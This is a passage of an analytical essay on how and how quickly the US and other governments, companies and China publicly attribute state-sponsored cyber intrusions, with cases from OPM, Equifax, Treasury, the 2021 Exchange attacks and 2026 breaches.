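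Domestic politics, however, gave the Obama administration a reason to speak. Bateman notes that naming an enemy can turn attention away from the victim's poor security, and here the victim was the government's own personnel office. The administration held back anyway, which suggests its reasons for silence were strong. The summit, the ordinary nature of the spying and the need to protect evidence fit the OPM record best. For Aurora, early doubt, diplomacy and the lack of an established way to respond fit best, though the evidence is thinner.

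### What naming is for, and the Chinese objection

Whether silence is a mistake depends on what naming the state would have achieved. Bateman sorts the aims of American attributions into three groups. The first is to deter or disrupt hackers and help their targets defend themselves. The second is to signal what the government will not accept, bring allies together and shape international norms. The third is to satisfy audiences at home. In a survey Bateman cites, Romanosky and Boudreaux asked fifteen senior American officials and experts why the government attributes intrusions publicly, and the most common answer was deterrence.

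Egloff and Smeets list similar goals and four factors that can help or hinder them: the intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation and what the government can do afterwards. They advise "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", which means keeping the goal constant and judging the risks of each case separately. They do not think more attribution is always better, but they warn that tolerating an intrusion quietly for a long time can lead other states to see the behaviour as legitimate. Clapper came close to calling the OPM breach legitimate when he commented on it.

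The Chinese contributors to the Carnegie volume think that Washington accuses other states too readily and on too little evidence. Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University, calls many accusations "ill-substantiated", meaning they lack either sound legal reasoning or enough published evidence. He argues that they deter nobody because they are easy to make, and that a state that faces them constantly will grow resentful. He proposes a standard of "clear and convincing" evidence that others can cross-check, which should vary with the gravity of the charge.

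The United States and Britain hold that international law does not oblige an accuser to publish its evidence. Americans in the project also replied that China's government controls its networks well enough to know whether an accusation is true, and that no country reveals its best sources. The two sides may be closer on the quality of proof than they sound, since US agencies already require "clear and convincing" evidence even for moderate confidence. Fan Yang also wants to see the evidence, which officials were reportedly unwilling to disclose in the OPM case.

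He has a fair point that audiences outside both governments cannot check either side's claims. But he proposes that an accuser should first have to consult the accused in confidence, within a time limit, which would slow the process. Lu similarly suggests a "buffer period" before any attribution goes public. Something like this happened without a rule in the OPM case, when the two governments discussed hacking in private in the late summer of 2015.

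### What hackers do after exposure

If publicly naming hackers stopped them, each month of silence would allow more hacking. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020) is one of the few attempts to test whether naming has that effect. Nine postgraduate students compared the activity of well-known hacking groups before and after public exposure, using published reports and then interviews with experts. The summary gives the number of groups as nine but lists eight.

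| Group | Linked to | What followed exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APT1 | Chinese military | 153 days to return to normal after a 2013 report; no recognisable activity after the 2014 charges |
| APT10 | Chinese Ministry of State Security | 8 to 10 weeks' pause after a 2017 report; disappeared after charges in 2018 |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | About three months' pause after charges in 2018 |
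| APT29 | Russian SVR or FSB | No clear effect |
| APT33 | Iran, probably a proxy | No clear effect |
| APT34 | Iran, probably a proxy | 8 to 10 weeks' pause after a large leak |
| APT38 | North Korea | No clear effect |
| Cobalt | Criminals | No clear effect |

The study concludes that exposure "unequivocally failed" as a deterrent but often caused friction, because groups had to rebuild their tools and servers. Most were back within about two months, and several came back more capable.

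The two Chinese groups that vanished are the exceptions. The five officers charged in 2014 belonged to APT1, the unit that Mandiant had exposed. The students attribute the effect to China's concern for its reputation and to APT1's reliance on custom-built malware, which it had to replace. They also think the remaining members probably moved to other groups. Much of the spying may therefore have continued after the name disappeared.

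The method has limits, which the students partly acknowledge. They could see only what companies had published, so they could not tell a group that had stopped from one that nobody had observed. Many observers believed APT29 had gone quiet, for example, until the security company ESET reported in 2019 that it had been working all along with new tools. APT1, too, may only have seemed to disappear. Most of the exposures were reports by security companies or criminal charges, so the study offers little evidence about plain government statements like Bolton's.

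American officials also blamed APT29 for SolarWinds. According to Columbia SIPA, the Norwegian and Dutch governments had tied the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service in February 2017. Naming the service did not prevent SolarWinds, its largest known operation, which began three years later.

The best evidence that pressure can work comes from the September 2015 agreement. American officials and security companies reported less Chinese espionage against US targets afterwards. In 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA still described the fall as dramatic, although he said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. Bateman reports that many American analysts credit the combination of public attribution, criminal charges and threatened sanctions. But the spying later returned to its earlier level. Some analysts concluded that the pressure had never been enough, and others blamed the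 wider breakdown in relations.

Xu instead credits the direct talks between the two leaders, and argues that accusations provoke retaliation. Her example is that the United States imposed sanctions on North Korea after the Sony attack, and by 2017 North Korean hackers were probing American electric companies. This is weak evidence, since North Korea may have had other reasons to probe them. Her account of 2015 is stronger, but the American account could also be true, since the charges could have brought China to the talks and the talks could have produced the agreement.

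Two years after the Columbia study, Bateman still considered it an open question whether public attribution works as a deterrent. A proper test would need secret intelligence on how foreign governments and hackers reacted. He also suspected that the effect on individual hackers had weakened, because exposure had become routine and they had learned to live with the risk.

### Whether speed matters

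In the chapter *Time* of *Inside the Enemy's Computer*, Guitton (2017) doubts that faster attribution is the right goal. He thinks the usual view, that governments should shorten the long search for the culprit so they can react before the situation changes, puts too much weight on the technical work. In national security cases, he argues, the passing of time matters less than the outside circumstances that shape the decision to accuse. The public expects a reaction after a violent act of sabotage, but a politically suitable moment may be slow to arrive after a quiet act of espionage. He sees attribution in such cases as an expression of a state's will to "maintain, increase or assert its power".

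The OPM case supports him. Better forensics would have done little to bring the naming forward, because by July 2015 the government had apparently decided not to name the state. The Dutch case also supports him, since the investigators knew who the culprits were on the first day. A long lag is therefore poor evidence that investigators are weak.

Guitton's argument concerns what suits the government, but the timing also matters to network defenders, who need warning quickly. The government can publish technical details without naming anybody, but people are more likely to read them if the state is named. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in 2020 that administrators have far more flaws than they have time to fix, and that they fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Egloff and Smeets quote her to support the view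 that attribution can improve defence.

Whether exposure hurts the hackers also depends on how quickly it comes. In the Columbia study, reports on the criminal group Cobalt had no effect because they came out after the group had finished its operation and changed its tools. APT29 usually had new malware ready before anyone exposed its old malware. By this logic, a statement as late as Bolton's on OPM, made 41 months after discovery, would not hurt the hackers.

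Waiting also has political risks. Security companies, members of Congress or leakers may speak first, making ministers look slow or secretive. Egloff and Smeets advise governments that cannot control the information to be more proactive. The Dutch had no leaks, which is another reason they could wait almost six months.

OPM told the public about the theft within about two months, so the people in the stolen files could take precautions, but the right precautions depend on who the thief is. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the data or commit fraud with it, while a foreign intelligence service would be more interested in finding officials to recruit or blackmail. Clapper's unguarded remark in June 2015 was more useful to the victims than Bolton's flat statement in 2018, because it came while they were still working out what to watch for.

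## The ways a state gets named, and how fast each is

How long a government takes to name a state depends partly on how it does so. Indictments and sanctions take longer because several departments have to agree on them first. In 2015 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, could call China the leading suspect in the Office of Personnel Management breach within weeks of its disclosure because his offhand remark committed nobody else.

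*Strategic Publicity?* (Lee, 2021), a Stanford thesis on how the US government attributes cyber operations, concluded that the government has no single process for naming states. It uses four channels, which Lee calls technical, criminal, official policy and unofficial policy. In the technical channel, agencies publish security advisories that describe hackers' methods so that others can defend themselves. The criminal channel runs through prosecutors and courts. Official policy covers government statements and sanctions, and unofficial policy covers officials telling reporters what no agency has announced. Security and technology companies also name states.

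| Channel | Case | Counted from | State named | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed officials | FBI crime database | 19 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | 15 |
| Notice to Congress | US Treasury | 8 December 2024 | 30 December 2024 | 22 |
| Company report | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About 60 |
| White House statement | SolarWinds | 8 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | At least 128 |
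| Indictment | Equifax | 29 July 2017 | 10 February 2020 | 926 |

The ranking is rough because it compares single cases of very different intrusions. But the order is what one would expect, given how many people have to agree and how much they have to prove.

Advisories are hard to rank by speed because agencies often time them to accompany another government action. On 15 April 2021, the day the White House named the SVR for SolarWinds, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on software flaws that the SVR was exploiting. The agencies knew the technical details earlier, but they publicly linked them to Russia only when the White House did.

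### A letter to Congress: the Treasury breach

On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust, which sells software for remote technical support, warned the US Treasury that hackers had stolen one of BeyondTrust's security keys. The hackers had used the key to access several Treasury employees' computers and some unclassified documents. In a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 30 December, Treasury attributed the breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group "based on available indicators". Reporters obtained the letter the same day, 22 days after the warning and 28 days after BeyondTrust first noticed something odd on 2 December.

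Treasury was quick partly because it had a legal deadline. A 2014 federal law gives an agency seven days to notify Congress once it has reason to believe that it has suffered a "major" incident, and Treasury's policy counts any intrusion by an advanced persistent threat as major. Once Treasury found that the hackers were such a threat, it had to report the intrusion. It therefore largely avoided the decision about whether to speak, which had delayed the naming of Russia in December 2020. If Treasury met the deadline, it concluded that the incident was major no earlier than 23 December, about two weeks after the warning.

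The law required Treasury to report the break-in, but its letter presumably didn't have to mention China. An assistant secretary for management signed the letter, and outsiders don't know whether the White House cleared the wording.

A department can name a state in a notice to Congress while publishing very little evidence. Treasury did not describe its indicators or give a confidence level, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as groundless the next day. The letter is still official because Treasury wrote it to Congress in its own name.

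Treasury went further on 17 January 2025, 40 days after the warning, by imposing sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker. It linked Yin to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. Sanctions require more than a letter because officials have to identify a person or company, cite a legal power and keep a record that could survive a challenge in court. The outgoing administration may have hurried because it had three days left in office.

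### An indictment: Equifax

On 29 July 2017, security staff at Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, noticed suspicious traffic on its network. On 7 September the company told the public that hackers had taken the personal data, including Social Security numbers, of about 145 million Americans. William Barr, the attorney general, announced charges against four members of the Chinese military on 10 February 2020, 926 days after the discovery and 886 after the disclosure.

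To charge anyone, prosecutors must persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause to believe these particular people committed the crime, so "available indicators" are not enough. Under the Justice Department's stricter rules, they should bring a case only if they expect to win it with admissible evidence. The case included a charge of economic espionage for a foreign government, which also needs approval from the department's National Security Division.

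The need for admissible evidence probably causes the most delay. An intelligence agency may identify the intruder from an intercepted message that it will never show to a jury, so the FBI has to establish the same facts again with subpoenas, search warrants and requests to foreign police. In the Equifax case, prosecutors said the hackers had hidden their location by routing traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, and had wiped their log files every day.

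Bloomberg reported much sooner, in September 2017, that the break-in showed signs of state-sponsored hackers. Diplomacy may also have affected the timing, because Washington and Beijing signed a trade agreement 26 days before Barr's announcement, but this is speculation.

Barr acknowledged that the United States does not normally charge members of another country's military or intelligence services. He justified the exception by citing the mass theft of ordinary people's data and of trade secrets. Washington was thus still reluctant in 2020 to condemn a kind of spying that it also practises. Barr also listed the OPM records among China's thefts, as Bolton had done in passing in 2018.

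The public had to wait for the indictment, but it contained far more information than Treasury's letter. It included four names, a military unit and an account of how the hackers worked inside the network, so other investigators could compare it with what they knew. Nobody has tested the evidence in court, and probably nobody will, because China does not hand over its soldiers for trial.

### Officials talking to reporters: the breaches of November 2026

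In November 2026, reports of intrusions into three parts of the US government came out within six days. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, reported on 19 November that security staff at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) had "uncovered a security incident". The next day CNN reported a hack of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share records on suspects, fugitives and missing people. On 24 November a third report described a breach of a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public, unclassified material. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed that breach through a source, who said no other systems were at risk.

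On 4 December The New York Times reported that officials thought hackers linked to China were probably behind all three.

| System | First known day | Public report | Days from first known day to 4 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USDA internal applications | 16 November | 19 November | 18 |
| FBI crime database | 19 November | 20 November | 15 |
| Spy agencies' open-source system | By 24 November | 24 November | At least 10 |

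The starting dates are less certain than those for Equifax or Treasury. The first comes from an internal USDA email, which a Daily Mail article dates to that Monday. doc maverick (2026), in *Cybersecurity breach at USDA triggers widespread shutdowns*, reposted the article on an internet forum. For the FBI database, Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, cites unnamed sources who said the attack took place on the Thursday. No agency has said when it discovered the breach of the open-source system.

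Suspicion of China was public before the 4 December report. In The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article of 24 November, people familiar with the matter said that investigators did not know who had breached the open-source system. Two of them said that early signs, including the hackers' use of an AI hacking tool called Artex, pointed to China. By 4 December, the officials had become more confident.

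Artex alone is weak evidence of who carried out an intrusion. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Chinese engineer released it for defenders in the summer of 2026 and that hackers adapted it. The developer withdrew the public code in October, but copies still circulate. Microsoft has said that state-aligned Chinese groups use it. But researchers have also linked it to scores of attacks on businesses worldwide, and anyone who kept a copy could have run it. Like the malware on Karen's computer, it makes Chinese state involvement more likely but doesn't prove it. The officials may have had better evidence, but they don't have to show it when they name a state unofficially.

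It doesn't establish the level of confidence either. Most readers know the 4 December report only through other outlets' summaries, which differ. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) called the hackers "suspected". Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), produced with AI tools, described officials as "quite confident" about the open-source system and used "likely" for the FBI database. Constantin's headline has no qualifier. Readers could check the original wording of an official statement, but here the only original is a newspaper's paraphrase of people it does not name.

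This kind of attribution is quick mainly because nobody has to approve it, and it does not oblige the government to respond. The officials who spoke on the record in November discussed only the breaches. President Trump told Fox News that the FBI hack was "not good". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that such incidents were common and the FBI was dealing with this one "in the ordinary course". ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment on 21 November. When The New York Times asked about China in December, the CIA declined to comment and the FBI and USDA did not reply, according to Inquisitr.

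No US agency appears to have formally blamed China since then, so these breaches remain unattributed under Rupp and Paulus's definition.

AI tools could shorten the time before an intrusion is noticed. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs an American company that sells offensive hacking services, said hackers who use Artex work faster but less stealthily. If Greig's sources are right, the press had the story of the FBI database a day after the attack, whereas the SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for at least seven months. Investigators who start sooner find fresher logs. But officials told The New York Times that AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, which leaves investigators with more cases to work through at once.

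### Why companies are faster

The AI company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days mapping the operation while it closed accounts and warned the organisations affected. On 13 November, about two months after detection, it published a report blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. The hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them.

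Anthropic had the evidence in its own records because the hackers were using its product. Google was in a similar position in 2009, when it found the Aurora intruders in its own network, and it went public four weeks later. Anthropic also did not have to consult ministers or get treaty partners to agree, though it said it had coordinated with the authorities.

In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr argues that separate attributors can each speak when they are ready, without waiting for the most hesitant. Companies also have a commercial reason to speak, since exposing a foreign government's hackers shows off their skill and brings good publicity. A government may stay silent to avoid pressure to punish the accused state or the awkwardness of condemning spying that it does itself, but companies have neither worry.

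Her main example is the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, before the 2016 election. The emails were later made public, so the operation went beyond espionage, but it is useful here because several channels named the same state for the same intrusion. The first to do so was CrowdStrike, the security company the DNC had hired to investigate.

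| Who blamed Russia | Date | Days after CrowdStrike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | 15 June 2016 | 0 |
| US government, in a joint agency statement | 7 October 2016 | 114 |
| US government, with sanctions | 29 December 2016 | 197 |
| US prosecutors, in an indictment | 13 July 2018 | 758 |
| Britain, Australia and New Zealand | 4 October 2018 | 841 |

The order matches the earlier table, except for the allies, and this time the difficulty of the intrusion cannot explain it. Other things also changed in that time, including the president, so the channels do not account for all of the extra time. Other companies confirmed CrowdStrike's finding within weeks. Microsoft likewise tied the 2021 Exchange attacks to a Chinese group it called Hafnium on the day it disclosed them, months before any government named China.

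Early company reports have practical value. Eichensehr notes that company reports usually contain more technical detail than government ones, including traces that other organisations can use to look for the same hackers and block them. A company can also publish what it found without exposing an intelligence source.

Anthropic's report was an exception because it gave less technical detail. Security researchers complained that it lacked the server addresses and similar traces they needed to search their own networks for the group and check who it was. This is partly because an AI company can see what the hackers typed and which accounts they used, but can't see most of the victims' networks or, like the investigators in Lin's example, who is at the keyboard.

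No process weighs how a company's findings will affect diplomacy, so a report can come out in the middle of a negotiation. The findings also commit no government to anything. It can be unclear whether an attribution comes from the company or from a government. Many companies warn the US government before they publish, and the government sometimes gives information to companies. Eichensehr cites a press report that when CrowdStrike blamed China for the OPM breach in July 2015, it relied on technical information from the US government. That month, the Obama administration was reported to have decided against a public accusation. The public could not tell whether officials were using CrowdStrike to name China without doing so themselves or someone was simply sharing data with a contractor.

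Eichensehr sees a further risk for governments, which she calls a "cyber-CSI effect" after the television series about forensic detectives. Detailed company reports teach the public to expect detailed evidence, so governments that offer only their word look weak. She thinks the mix of attributors is healthy on balance, because companies have an incentive to confirm or debunk one another's findings and different audiences trust different accusers. Others would prefer a single international body, and one proposal, from the RAND study by Davis and colleagues, would exclude states from it entirely. Eichensehr sees merit in such a body but expects it to need considerable time and money to become credible, and wants other attributors to continue alongside it.

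In a later article, Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law require governments that publicly blame a state to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have opposed setting such standards. The Equifax indictment would come close to meeting Eichensehr's, but the Treasury letter would fail, so the rule would probably slow the quickest official channel.

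### A correction within two days

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) explains that QScan scanned networks for weaknesses from many machines at once. Both platforms had fixed web addresses written into their code, so whoever controlled those addresses could cut the platforms off. According to the department's release, quoted in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*, a state-sponsored group called QTFY ran the platforms. Its members worked for a private company in Nanjing whose paying clients included the MSS and the Chinese military.

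Seizing domains is another form of the criminal channel, and it requires less than an indictment. The FBI sets out its evidence in a sworn affidavit, and a judge decides whether that evidence justifies the seizure. Nobody has to identify a defendant whom prosecutors could convict.

The department's unsworn press release went further than the affidavit, listing the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA, the Justice Department itself and several other agencies as victims. The Washington Times (2026) repeated the list that day and also called them victims. In the affidavit, the FBI had stated that the hackers targeted all of these bodies but compromised only some. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department then changed "victims" to "targets".

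On 27 August, a day before the correction, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the American statement "lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head", in the wording of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, 2026). CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) described the reply as a warning against "smearing" Beijing. The mismatch with the affidavit is enough to explain the correction. The headline of The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) suggests that the protest forced the change, but the article gives only the order of events.

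The mistake was narrow. The department did not withdraw its claim that QTFY works for the Chinese state, so Bateman's finding that nobody has proved an American public attribution wrong still holds. The mistake came from someone turning a careful document into a striking announcement, not from rushing the finding, since the FBI traced the campaign back to 2018. But Beijing, which had denied the whole statement, could then point to an error that Washington had admitted. Repeated errors like this would make it harder for the public to trust a government that withholds most of its evidence.

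### How China accuses the United States

Lin Jian also called the United States the world's biggest hacking empire and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. He complained that Washington had never responded to such cases.

The claim dates from 19 October 2025, when the MSS announced that it had "solid evidence" against the NSA, as Feng (2026) recalls in *China rejects US cyber smear*, another Global Times article. The ministry posted the accusation on social media, and China's national cyber emergency centre published a technical report alongside it. By their account, the NSA began in March 2022 by breaking into the phones of employees at the National Time Service Centre through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. It later used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and deployed 42 hacking tools. The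 US embassy did not address the claim directly and replied that China was the most persistent cyber threat to American networks.

China combines channels that the United States tends to keep apart. An intelligence ministry makes the accusation in its own name, technical staff supply the evidence, and diplomats repeat it whenever the United States accuses China of something. Companies also take part. In September 2022 a state virus-response centre and the Chinese security company 360 jointly blamed the NSA for hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, 75 days after the university disclosed the attack. China also has an equivalent of the indictment. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they described as NSA operatives and accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games that February.

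The Chinese technical reports contain more detail than Treasury's letter did, but outsiders can't check the logs behind them. Fan Yang's proposed standard in Levite and colleagues would apply equally to the MSS and the White House.

The MSS made its Time Service Center accusation 1,304 days, or about 43 months, after the first break-in it alleges. The accusation came eleven days before President Xi met President Trump in South Korea. Beijing may have wanted the kind of leverage that the 2014 charges gave Washington.

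## Why joint statements take months: the 2021 Exchange attacks and Salt Typhoon

Britain, Australia and New Zealand blamed Russia for the theft of the Democratic Party's emails 727 days after the US government first did. A government can avoid such a gap by waiting for its allies to speak with it. The United States waited in 2021, after hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, and formally blamed China 139 days after the public learned of the attacks. In 2024, US agencies did not wait for allies and blamed China for Salt Typhoon, a campaign against telephone companies, about a month after the first press report. The allies joined in stages, and agencies from 13 countries signed a joint advisory ten months later.

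### The Exchange attacks, January to July 2021

Exchange is email software that many organisations run on their own servers. According to KrebsOnSecurity's (2021) timeline, a researcher at DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, reported flaws in the software to Microsoft on 5 January. The next day Volexity, an American company, spotted hackers exploiting flaws that had no patch, and later found traces of attacks from 3 January. Volexity warned Microsoft on 2 February, and Microsoft planned to release a fix on 9 March.

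In the last days of February the hackers moved from selected targets to mass attacks, planting backdoors on any vulnerable server they found. Microsoft released the fix on 2 March, a week early. By 5 March at least 30,000 American organisations had a backdoor on their servers. Other hackers joined in, and the security company ESET soon counted at least ten groups using the flaws.

When Microsoft released the fix for Exchange, it blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it described as state-sponsored and based in China. Governments took until 19 July to name China.

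| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 January | Earliest attack that Volexity later traced | −3 |
| 6 January | Volexity detects the attacks | 0 |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the fix and names Hafnium | 55 |
| 28 May | US prosecutors file charges against four hackers from another Chinese group, APT40, and keep them secret | 142 |
| 14 June | NATO leaders call on China to act responsibly in cyberspace | 159 |
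| 19 July | The United States and its allies make their statements | 194 |

The attribution lag is therefore 194 days, compared with at least 128 for SolarWinds.

### What each government was willing to write

The allies did not sign a common text. Each published its own on the same day, so anyone can compare how far they went.

| Who spoke on 19 July | Whom they blamed for the Exchange attacks |
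| --- | --- |
| United States | Hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), "with a high degree of confidence" |
| Australia and Canada | The MSS |
| United Kingdom | "Chinese state-backed actors" |
| New Zealand | "Chinese state-sponsored actors" |
| Norway | Unnamed hackers operating "from China", for a breach of its parliament's email |
| European Union | Unnamed hackers operating "from the territory of China" |
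| NATO | Nobody, though it acknowledged that some allies had blamed China |
| Japan | Nobody, because it did not mention Exchange |

The American wording comes from the White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021). The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible* reports that the NCSC was "almost certain" a Chinese state-backed actor had started the attacks, but thought it only "highly likely" that Hafnium was associated with the Chinese state. Britain blamed the MSS by name that day, but for the activity of two other groups, APT40 and APT31.

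The Council of the EU's declaration *China* (2021) linked APT40 and APT31 to spying from Chinese territory but did not connect either group to the government. The EU asked the Chinese authorities to "detect, investigate and address the situation", much as Hillary Clinton had asked them to look into the Google intrusions eleven years earlier. In *Borrell statement / malicious cyber activities from China*, Bütikofer welcomed the declaration on behalf of the Greens in the European Parliament. But he called it "deplorable" that Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, could not agree with the US secretary of state on whom to blame.

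NATO's statement condemned malicious cyber activity in general, not China specifically. It "acknowledge[d] national statements" by members such as Canada, Britain and the United States, and called on "all States, including China" to honour their commitments. In the same paragraph it offered China a "constructive dialogue". US officials nevertheless told reporters that the alliance was condemning Chinese cyber activities for the first time, and Tucker (2021), in *Microsoft Exchange hack caused by China, U.S. and allies say*, reported it as NATO's first public condemnation of China for hacking. Soesanto (2021), in *The 19th of July*, a close comparison of all the statements, disagrees, and the text supports him.

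Some smaller countries went further than the organisations they belong to. Estonia's foreign ministry held the MSS responsible for the Exchange attacks, and Romania's tied APT40 to China. But Soesanto found that nine of the 27 EU governments did not mention the EU declaration on their foreign ministries' or EU missions' Twitter accounts, and that France and Germany only reposted it. Silence or a repost is weak evidence of disagreement, because a government that has already agreed to a text may see no need to promote it.

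The softer wording may have spared the EU some trouble. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Zhao Lijian, answered the American and allied accusations the next day without mentioning the EU declaration. However, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported that China's mission to the EU did respond.

### How officials explained the delay

On the evening before the announcement, a reporter asked why the Exchange attribution had taken longer than others. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), an unnamed official called this "a fair one" and gave three reasons:

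- The government wanted high confidence, because the attacks had hit tens of thousands of systems and because it had discovered that people on the MSS payroll were also running ransomware for profit.
- It wanted to publish technical help for defenders at the same time. The NSA (2021) and two other agencies released an advisory the next day that described more than 50 techniques used by Chinese hackers.
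- "Most importantly", it had shared the details with allies and invited them to join. The official said the team had been working on this "for a number of months".

Tucker's news report gave the first two reasons but not the third, so many readers never learned that the allies had contributed to the delay.

Other evidence on the timing fits the official's account, at least for the last few weeks. In June Anne Neuberger of the White House said that the attribution would come "in the coming weeks", according to Nextgov's *White House Plans to Attribute the Microsoft Exchange Hack Soon* (2021), so the decision to speak had been made by then. The White House also did not wait for the investigation to end. On 19 July President Biden explained the lack of further punishment by saying "The investigation is not finished", according to KTVZ's *US blames China for hacks, opening new front in cyber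 offensive*.

The clean-up cannot explain much of the delay after April. Microsoft said 92 per cent of customers had patched by the end of March. Patching does not remove existing backdoors, but in April the US government announced that it had carried out operations to protect servers the hackers had already entered.

Soesanto has a less flattering explanation. He thinks American intelligence knew little about Hafnium. He points out that the White House did not use the group's name, prosecutors charged nobody over Exchange and the Treasury imposed no sanctions. In his view, Washington mainly wanted to accuse APT40, on which it had solid evidence, and used the Exchange attacks to recruit allies because nearly all of them had victims of those attacks. The charges it published that day concerned APT40's hacking between 2011 and 2018. Most of the victims in those charges were American, and only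 two were in Europe.

The missing name proves little, since the United States also left out the group's label when it blamed the MSS for APT10's hacking in 2018, as Soesanto himself points out. The White House was confident enough to blame the MSS for the Exchange attacks, but Soesanto was probably right that it could not yet identify the individuals behind them. The Justice Department did not announce charges over the attacks until July 2025, more than four years after Microsoft named Hafnium.

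### The work of building a coalition

The government with the evidence must first decide what it can show to whom. Sharing is easiest within the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is harder in the EU, where Soesanto says governments are unwilling to share classified material with all 26 other members. The EU's intelligence centre relies on what members volunteer. A classified slide that the Council accidentally released to Soesanto mapped 19 Chinese hacking groups as of January 2019, but APT40 was not among them. When the EU named APT40 two and a half years later, some members may have been relying heavily on American evidence.

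**Reaching a separate assessment.** Each government then has to decide whether it agrees, and governments may not even be judging the same thing. Soesanto suggests that Australia and Canada counted only Hafnium's first break-ins as the Exchange campaign, and so blamed one ministry, while Britain and New Zealand probably included the groups that came after it, and so blamed "actors" in the plural. The allies also differed over APT40. Canada thought that the group "almost certainly" consisted of elements of the MSS office in Hainan, a southern Chinese province, while Britain thought it "highly likely" that the office sponsored the group. Whether hackers are employees or sponsored outsiders matters when a government is deciding how directly to accuse a state.

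Japan went further in 2021 than it ever had, assessing for itself that the Chinese government was "highly likely" to be behind APT40. In 2018 it had only acknowledged its allies' finding that APT10 was based in China. It probably left the Exchange attacks out of its 2021 assessment because they barely affected Japan. A Japanese security researcher had found only 194 vulnerable servers there in March, out of about 167,000 worldwide.

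Governments do not publish their legal advice, so nobody outside can say how long the legal review took. Lawyers might have worried about the White House's claim that MSS contractors ran ransomware and extortion schemes for their own profit. A state is legally responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The official on the call said the ministry knew about the schemes, which is not the same as directing them. Soesanto found that, of all the allies, only Australia repeated the accusation about contractors, although the White House had put it first.

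The EU relied on a voluntary norm, accepted by all UN members in 2015, that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber activity. A government can ask China to respect that norm without proving who gave the hackers their orders.

Each ally wrote its own statement, so Washington did not have to negotiate a single text with all of them, but NATO and the EU still needed wording that all their members accepted. NATO reused language its leaders had approved at their Brussels summit on 14 June, and *United States Joins with Allies, Including NATO, to Attribute Malicious Cyber Activities* traces the joint attribution to commitments from the June summits with NATO, the G7 and the EU. If the allies needed those summits to agree on how to talk about China, they could hardly have been ready before mid-June.

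The EU's procedure probably did not cause the months of delay. Its High Representative for foreign affairs, then Borrell, can issue a declaration on behalf of the EU only if no member state objects. Diplomats from the 27 countries first agree on the text in a working party on cyber issues. The Council, where the governments meet, then adopts it through a "silent" written procedure, in which the text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Sanctions take longer because they must also go through a second working party and the member states' ambassadors.

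Soesanto infers from the published agendas that the diplomats discussed the declaration on China between 28 June and 13 July. If so, the formal EU process took at most three weeks of the 139 days. The need for unanimity seems to have weakened the declaration more than it delayed it, but informal persuasion may have started long before the declaration appeared on an agenda.

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) was not surprised by the EU's caution, given European sensitivities over economic links with China. Japan may have had similar worries. Its foreign ministry's press secretary, rather than the minister, delivered the statement, and Soesanto suspects that Tokyo wanted to protect ministerial talks with Beijing on other matters. But the EU's usual practice is enough to explain its wording. Soesanto counted six EU declarations on cyber issues since 2017, apart from those on sanctions, and none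 of them attributed an attack. When the United States blamed Russia for SolarWinds, the EU only expressed solidarity, though it had far less reason to be gentle with Russia.

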